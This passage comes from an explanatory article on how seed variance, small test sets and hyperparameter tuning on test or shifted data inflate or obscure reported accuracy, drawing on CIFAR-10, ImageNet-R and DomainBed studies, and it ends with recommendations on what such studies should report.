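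Jordan's results suggest that in long training runs, it hardly matters which source of randomness researchers vary. When only the starting weights changed, 64-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when the data order and augmentation changed too. Even multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 produced a network that disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images after 128 epochs, almost the same as the 5.19% for two unrelated seeds.

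The two findings are compatible, because the largest source of variation in Bouthillier and colleagues' study was the choice of data, which Jordan held fixed. Jordan also ran this experiment only on ordinary test images, so for shifted images it is safer to vary all the random elements, which takes no extra compute. If a method includes pretraining, the pretraining should ideally vary too, though few researchers can afford to repeat it.

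Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often common ways of comparing methods give wrong answers. Comparing single runs produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. They propose calling method A better than B only if A probably wins at least 75% of the time when each runs once, and if chance can't explain its wins. If scores are normally distributed, a 75% win rate means that A's average is about one standard deviation above B's. This rule produced false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

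### Three seeds on ImageNet-R

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026; not the LAION-C team) shows how little a few training runs can establish. Its classifier processes a coarse version of a picture and then zooms in on up to four regions. One variant processes the centre of each region a second time, in sharper detail. Another does the same but also blurs the edges of wide regions, much as human vision is less sharp away from the centre.

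In single runs on ImageNet-R, the variant without blurring scored 85.90% and the variant with blurring scored 85.13%. The researchers then trained each variant with three seeds, using one graphics processor instead of three. In these runs, the variant with blurring led 85.27% to 85.17%. The 95% interval for this 0.10-point lead runs from −0.62 to 0.82 points, so either variant could be clearly better.

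The interval is so wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. Across the three seeds, the differences between the variants have a standard deviation of about 0.29 points, which gives a standard error of 0.17. With three runs, the interval extends 4.303 standard errors either way, as *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) points out, whereas with many runs it would extend 1.96. That paper also notes that a sign test, which counts only how often each method wins, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds, since two equal methods would produce a 3–0 result a quarter of the time. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

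If 0.29 points is about right, detecting a true difference of 0.1 points would take about 66 seeds, while five would be enough for a difference of 0.5. However, the networks were fine-tuned on 90% of ImageNet-R and tested on the remaining 3,000 images, so the study isn't a test of distribution shift. Networks that have never trained on renditions may vary by a different amount.

The three runs don't prove that the variants are equally good either, and the researchers don't claim that they do. Knopov and Shvai recommend a separate test for equivalence, in which researchers first choose a margin too small to matter and call two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within it. Here that interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6 points, so the variants would count as equivalent only with a margin of about 0.6 points or more.

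Knopov and Shvai apply the equivalence test to two methods of training a network that detects unfamiliar images. They measure the chance that the network ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, with a margin of 1 point. An earlier study had trained the network only twice with each method, which gave about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would take twelve runs of each method, even if the two were exactly equal.

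## Choosing hyperparameters on small or shifted test data

Scores vary between training runs, so a few runs per method are often too few to tell apart two methods with close scores. Searching over many settings adds a bias to this noise. A setting is a complete choice of hyperparameters, such as a learning rate of 0.01 with weak augmentation. If researchers train a network with 30 settings, test them all on the same images and report the best score, the winner will often be a setting that happened to suit those images.

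### The best of thirty settings

Suppose all 30 settings are equally good. Their measured accuracies still scatter around the true value, and the highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. This figure rises only slowly with the number of settings, to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

If the networks made independent errors, the standard deviation would be the usual standard error of an accuracy. At a true accuracy of 75.6%, that is 1.36 points with 1,000 images and 0.43 points with 10,000. The best of 30 settings would therefore look 2.8 and 0.9 points better than it is, respectively.

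In practice, networks tend to fail on the same images, and these shared errors give no setting an advantage. If d, the share of images on which just one of two settings is right, is the same for every pair, the difference between two scores has variance d/n, as in any paired comparison. Each setting contributes half of that, so the winner's expected advantage is

2.04 · √(d / (2n)).

The table gives this advantage in percentage points.

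| Share of images on which just one of two settings is right | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (independent errors) | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 15% (average pair of ImageNet models) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 5% (closely related networks) | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The 15% comes from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which compared 66 ImageNet models with an average accuracy of 75.6%. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

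Because all 30 settings are equally good in this example, the winner's whole advantage would disappear on new images.

### 36,000 networks tuned on test data

In a real search, some settings are better than others, and the best one may score highest on any set of images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much researchers gain by tuning directly on the test set. Each run of the experiment had four steps.

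1. Draw a training set at random, with replacement, from a pool of labelled examples. Split the examples that were never drawn, about 37% of the pool, into equal validation and test sets.
2. Train 30 networks with random settings. For CIFAR-10, the settings covered the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), momentum, length of training and random seed.
3. Choose one network by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy.
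4. Subtract the first network's test accuracy from the second's. The difference is the gain from tuning on the test set.

They did 30 runs for each of eight networks on five tasks, which required training 36,000 networks. MNIST-1D is a small artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals. CoLA, MRPC and RTE are language tasks, for which they fine-tuned pretrained models.

| Task | Test examples | Average gain in points | Range across the eight networks | Runs with no gain |
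|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain is about half the standard deviation between runs (0.21 to 0.29 points). In 116 of 240 runs there was no gain, nearly always because the same setting scored best on both the validation and test sets.

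The gain of 0.12 points is also smaller than we would expect if the settings were equally good. Based on the chance variation among Jordan's long-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the best of 30 equally good settings would gain about 0.28 points on a test set of this size. The actual gain is closer to what we would expect from the best of three, probably because most settings in a random search are too poor to score highest by chance.

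The gains on the smaller test sets are much larger. RTE has about a twentieth as many test examples as CIFAR-10, which by itself would make the gain 4.7 times as large, but the gain on RTE is 15 times that on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on small language tasks is noisy, and the models make far more errors there, so their predictions can differ on more examples.

Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant effect for all 40 combinations of network and task. The network chosen on the test set has the highest test score by definition, so the gain can't be negative and a significant effect was almost guaranteed. The size of the gain is more informative than its significance.

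The eight networks ranked the same on CIFAR-10 whether the researchers tuned them on validation images or on the test set, because tuning on the test set raised all eight scores by about the same amount. On the language tasks, only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. These results are reassuring only if researchers tune every network in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-44 scored 93.61% and a VGG network scored 93.58% when both were tuned on validation images. Tuning the VGG network on the test set raised its score to 93.71%, enough to overtake the ResNet-44 tuned on validation images.

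Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is fairly harmless when everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly. It is common; the standard PyTorch example code for ImageNet, for instance, checks the network on the validation set after every epoch and keeps the best version, although most papers use that set as their test set.

The experiment has limits, most of which its authors point out. Random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, so Bayesian optimisation and human researchers, which do, could achieve larger gains. Thirty settings is a small search, although a rerun with 100 settings for one network on MNIST-1D gave similar results. Each run also represents a single search rather than years of a research community reusing a test set and publishing what worked.

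The experiment did not include tuning on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Its closest substitute was CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000-image companion set on which all classifiers score lower than on CIFAR-10. Networks chosen on the CIFAR-10 test images scored no higher on CIFAR-10.1 than those chosen on validation images (86.12% and 86.16%), so the gain from choosing on test images did not carry over. Choosing directly on CIFAR-10.1 gave 86.55%. The extra 0.4 points could be luck, so they don't show that the chosen settings suit such images better. If exactly one of any two settings were right on 5% of the images, luck alone would add 0.7 points to the score of the best of 30 equally good settings.

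A hyperparameter search on a strongly shifted test set could improve measured accuracy more, because networks trained with the same recipe differ more in true accuracy on such images. Part of the gain would be real, but it might not carry over to other kinds of images.

### Why a heavily used test set can last

In theory, reusing a test set can greatly inflate scores. If someone submits 1,000 lists of random guesses on a two-class task and takes a majority vote among the lists that score above 50%, the result will score well above 50% on the same test set, even though every guess was random. According to Mania and colleagues, adaptive strategies of this kind can inflate scores by on the order of √(k/n) for k models and n images. For models fixed in advance, the error is on the order of √(log k / n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 images, these expressions equal about 0.32 and 0.026.

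Yet the order of classifiers hardly changed on ImageNetV2, even though the old test set had been reused for years. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between models. On 55.9% of ImageNet's test images, at least 60 of their 66 models were right, and on another 4.7%, all 66 were wrong. There is little or no chance of picking a model by luck on such images.

With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75.6%, the chance that one model's score is off by more than 1 percentage point is about 2 in 10 million. The chance that this happens to at least one of k models is at most k times as large, so researchers can test 257,397 models before it could reach 5%. But this calculation treats the models as if no two scores were ever off at the same time. If one model's score is accurate and a second model is right on mostly the same images, the second score is unlikely to be far off.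 Accounting for this allows about four times as many models. The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest.

The same calculation gives a much weaker guarantee for small test sets. With 10,000 images, one model's score is off by more than 1 point about 2% of the time, so simply adding up the models' chances of error gives a guarantee for only two models. With 1,000 images, even a single score is off by more than 1 point almost half the time. Similarity between the models still reduces how much the top scorer benefits from luck, but it can't make up for so few images.

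Networks from a single search are also similar. Mania and colleagues took 20 random designs from an automatic search on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. On average, two of these networks were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors were independent. The figure was 97.6% for the 20 designs that the search ranked highest, so using earlier scores to guide the search didn't produce less similar networks. But all these measurements come from ordinary test images, and networks may be less similar on shifted ones.

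### When the validation images are few

Tuning on separate validation images avoids an inflated test score, but if there are few of them, the chosen hyperparameters may be poor. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, which compares ten specialised methods with ordinary training on five small datasets. One of these is ciFAIR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 whose test set has no near-copies of training images. They used only 500 of its images for training and validation combined.

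On ciFAIR-10, the cosine loss method reached 52.4% with settings chosen on validation images. In another experiment, Brigato and colleagues measured test accuracy directly across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and the best combination scored about 5 points higher. They suggest that the search on validation images may have missed the best settings, or that the best settings for those images may not have been the best for the test images.

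The second explanation is plausible. If a fifth of the 500 images served as a validation set, each validation score would have a standard error of about 5 points. The higher test-set score is also slightly inflated because it is the best of many, but with 10,000 test images this should explain only about a point of the difference. Lucky training runs may explain some more.

Tuning still raised the average accuracy of ordinary training over the five datasets from 57.7% with the usual default settings to 70.2%. Only one of the ten specialised methods clearly beat tuned ordinary training. Many published gains had come from comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline. For example, an earlier paper reported 67.6% for cosine loss and 51.9% for ordinary training on a dataset of bird species. When Brigato and colleagues tuned both, cosine loss scored 66.9% and ordinary training 70.8%.

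Cross-validation makes better use of scarce images. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the images into five parts, train five networks that each leave out a different part, and average the five scores on the omitted parts, so every image serves for validation once. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) compared this with two kinds of single split, in which a fifth of the images serves for validation. The fixed version uses the same split for every hyperparameter setting, and the reshuffled version draws a new one for each.

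The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. With 100 chest X-rays, the chosen setting's validation score was 0.116 closer to its test score under cross-validation than under a fixed split. With 3,000 X-rays, it was only 0.012 closer. Results for skin lesions were similar. On Tiny ImageNet, where the smallest training pool had 2,000 images, all three procedures predicted the test score almost perfectly.

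Cross-validation mainly improved the forecast and rarely led to a much better classifier. With 100 X-rays, it improved the final ResNet-18 by 0.051, but with 100 skin images the gain was only 0.007, well within the margin of error. With 1,000 or more images, the differences were tiny. Buturović gave every procedure the same number of settings to try, so cross-validation took about five times as much computing.

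The reshuffled split gave a worse forecast than the fixed one in 11 of 12 medical comparisons, probably because reshuffling scores each setting on different validation images. Some settings then get easier images than others, so the scores vary more and the winner's score is more inflated.

### Choosing settings for a shift

Even a large validation set doesn't guarantee a good choice of hyperparameters if the test images come from a different source. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have no official validation split, so researchers choose hyperparameters on either ordinary photographs or the test images themselves.

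Tuning hyperparameters only on ordinary photographs can lead to the wrong choice. For example, it would have ruled out style transfer, which made ResNet-50 slightly worse on photographs but better on renditions.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied how to choose hyperparameters for domain generalization, which means training on pictures from several known sources, called domains, to do well on an unseen one. For example, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a network might train on the first three and be tested on sketches. The paper introduced DomainBed, a program that compares training methods under the same conditions, using three rules for choosing hyperparameters. With sketches as the test domain, the rules work as follows.

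- **Training-domain validation** holds back 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons and chooses the setting with the highest accuracy on all these images together. This makes sense if sketches resemble the training domains closely enough.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains three networks for each setting, each without one of the three training domains, and tests each network on the domain it missed. The setting with the best average wins, and a new network then trains on all three domains. The rule treats domains as random draws from a wider collection of domains.
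- **Test-domain validation**, or the oracle, chooses the setting with the highest accuracy on 20% of the sketches. The final score comes from the other 80%.

The oracle therefore uses knowledge of the test domain but, unlike the tuning in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, it chooses hyperparameters and scores models on different images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still don't accept it as a valid benchmark, since a real user wouldn't have access to labelled images from an unseen domain. They also limit it to one evaluation per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training.

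### Ordinary training holds its own

A year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published a comparison of 14 methods on seven datasets under the same title, for which they trained 58,000 networks. They tried 20 random settings of each method for each test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, data splits and starting weights. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods.

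| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Mixup between domains | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on all training images, regardless of domain. CORAL makes the network's features have the same mean and covariance in every domain. IRM trains the network to produce features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain, and Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

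Under two of the three rules, no method beats ordinary training by more than one point. Under the third, leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL leads by 1.8 points, although the paper states that the one-point limit holds for all three. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training.

Results for a method called RSC show how much evaluation conditions matter. RSC scored 87.8% on PACS in its original paper. In DomainBed, with training-domain validation, it scored 85.2%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training.

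Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give several reasons why ordinary training did well. They used a ResNet-50, whereas some earlier work used a ResNet-18, and the larger network added almost 4 points of accuracy. Many specialised methods also have settings that make them behave like ordinary training, so a good hyperparameter search can help them match its accuracy. The researchers stress that their result applies only to their setup.

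The rule for selecting hyperparameters can affect accuracy more than the training method does. In Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of coloured digits, the link between colour and class differs between domains. With training-domain validation, IRM reaches 52.0% accuracy and ordinary training reaches 51.5%. With the oracle, IRM reaches 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. Networks that use colour score well on validation images from the training domains, so training-domain validation rejects the settings that make IRM useful. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem during training, when versions of a network that did well on training-domain validation images often did badly on the test domain.

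Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real task most closely but gave the worst results. For ordinary training, it scored 3.4 points lower than training-domain validation. About 2 of these points come from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. One is held out for the final test and another for validation, so each network in the search trains on a single domain and can't learn that colour is unreliable. Without that dataset, the gap is about 1.5 points.

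### What later work adds

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) accepts the main result and tries to explain it. One possible reason it gives is that some methods don't fit even their training data well. Some newer methods do better than ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results on four DomainBed datasets with training-domain validation. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training averages 59.8%, Fishr 60.8% and SAGM 61.9%. Ordinary training also reaches 61.9% with a small vision transformer, so changing the network gained as much as switching to SAGM.

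Even a 2-point lead is hard to interpret, because scores for the same method differ between papers. CORAL averages 58.1% in the 2026 results but 61.0% in the 2021 DomainBed results on the same four datasets, with the same type of network and selection rule. Ordinary training scores 59.8% in both. So CORAL is worse than ordinary training or better than Fishr, depending on which paper we use.

Researchers still disagree about how to choose settings. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) follows DomainBed's default of 20 settings and training-domain validation, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses the oracle. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results under both rules but tries only five settings per method because computing time was limited. It argues that this is fair because the limit applies to every method, but a method with many hyperparameters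 probably loses more from such a short search than ordinary training does.

*Moment Alignment* also defends the oracle as the more realistic rule, because people rarely deploy a model without checking it on a little data from the new domain. That is reasonable, but a little data may not be enough to choose between settings. If exactly one of two settings is right on 10% of images, the difference in their accuracy measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried to limit the oracle to a small set of images and gave up because the results varied too much. Someone with labelled images from the new domain could also train on them.

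Could a better rule manage without test-domain images? Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed one on two datasets. It starts with 64 settings, keeps the 16 with the best training-domain validation, and then chooses among these by

score = mean accuracy on left-out domains − standard deviation across those domains.

The score favours settings with similar accuracy across domains. A setting with accuracies of 80%, 78% and 60% on three left-out domains scores 63.7, while one with 72%, 71% and 70% scores 70.2.

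Zaveri then froze the rule and tested it on two new datasets, one from camera traps and one of car interiors, with 14 test domains in total. Compared with simple training-domain validation, the rule gained an average of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with effects ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit of up to one point, and it comes from short training runs with one type of network. But Zaveri tested the finished rule on datasets that weren't used to design it, which avoids a mistake that is easy to overlook. A researcher who tries several selection rules and keeps the one that works best on the test domains has tuned on those domains, even if the rule itself doesn't use them.

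### What a study should report

Researchers who tune hyperparameters for a small shifted test set should report which images they used to choose the settings. If they used the test images, they should also report the test score of the settings that ordinary validation would have chosen. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on access to the test set.

The researchers should report how many settings they tried for each method, including the baseline, and over what ranges. The total should include random seeds and versions of a network saved during training, since keeping the best of 20 saved versions is also a search. It should also include abandoned attempts if the researchers looked at their test scores.

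Readers also need to know how often one setting classifies a test image correctly and another doesn't, because luck can raise the best score more when settings differ more often. On ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs, if settings differ on 5% of images, the best of 30 equally good settings would appear about 0.4 points better than it is. On the 1,000 photographs of Real Blurry Images, with differences on 10%, it would appear about 1.4 points better. If the best of 30 settings beats the average by no more than luck would produce, the result is not evidence that the setting is better.

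Retraining the winning setting with new seeds removes the effect of a lucky original seed, but removing the effect of a lucky match with the test images requires new images. ImageNet-R is large enough to split. With 5,000 images for choosing settings and 25,000 for the final score, the 95% interval at 50% accuracy would hardly widen. Halving ImageNet-A would widen the interval from 1.1 to 1.6 points either way and leave fewer than 20 photographs per class in each half.

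Researchers can also choose hyperparameters on one shifted test set and report results on another, which shows whether a gain extends beyond one kind of image. They have to check that the two sets don't overlap. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, for example, share many line drawings.
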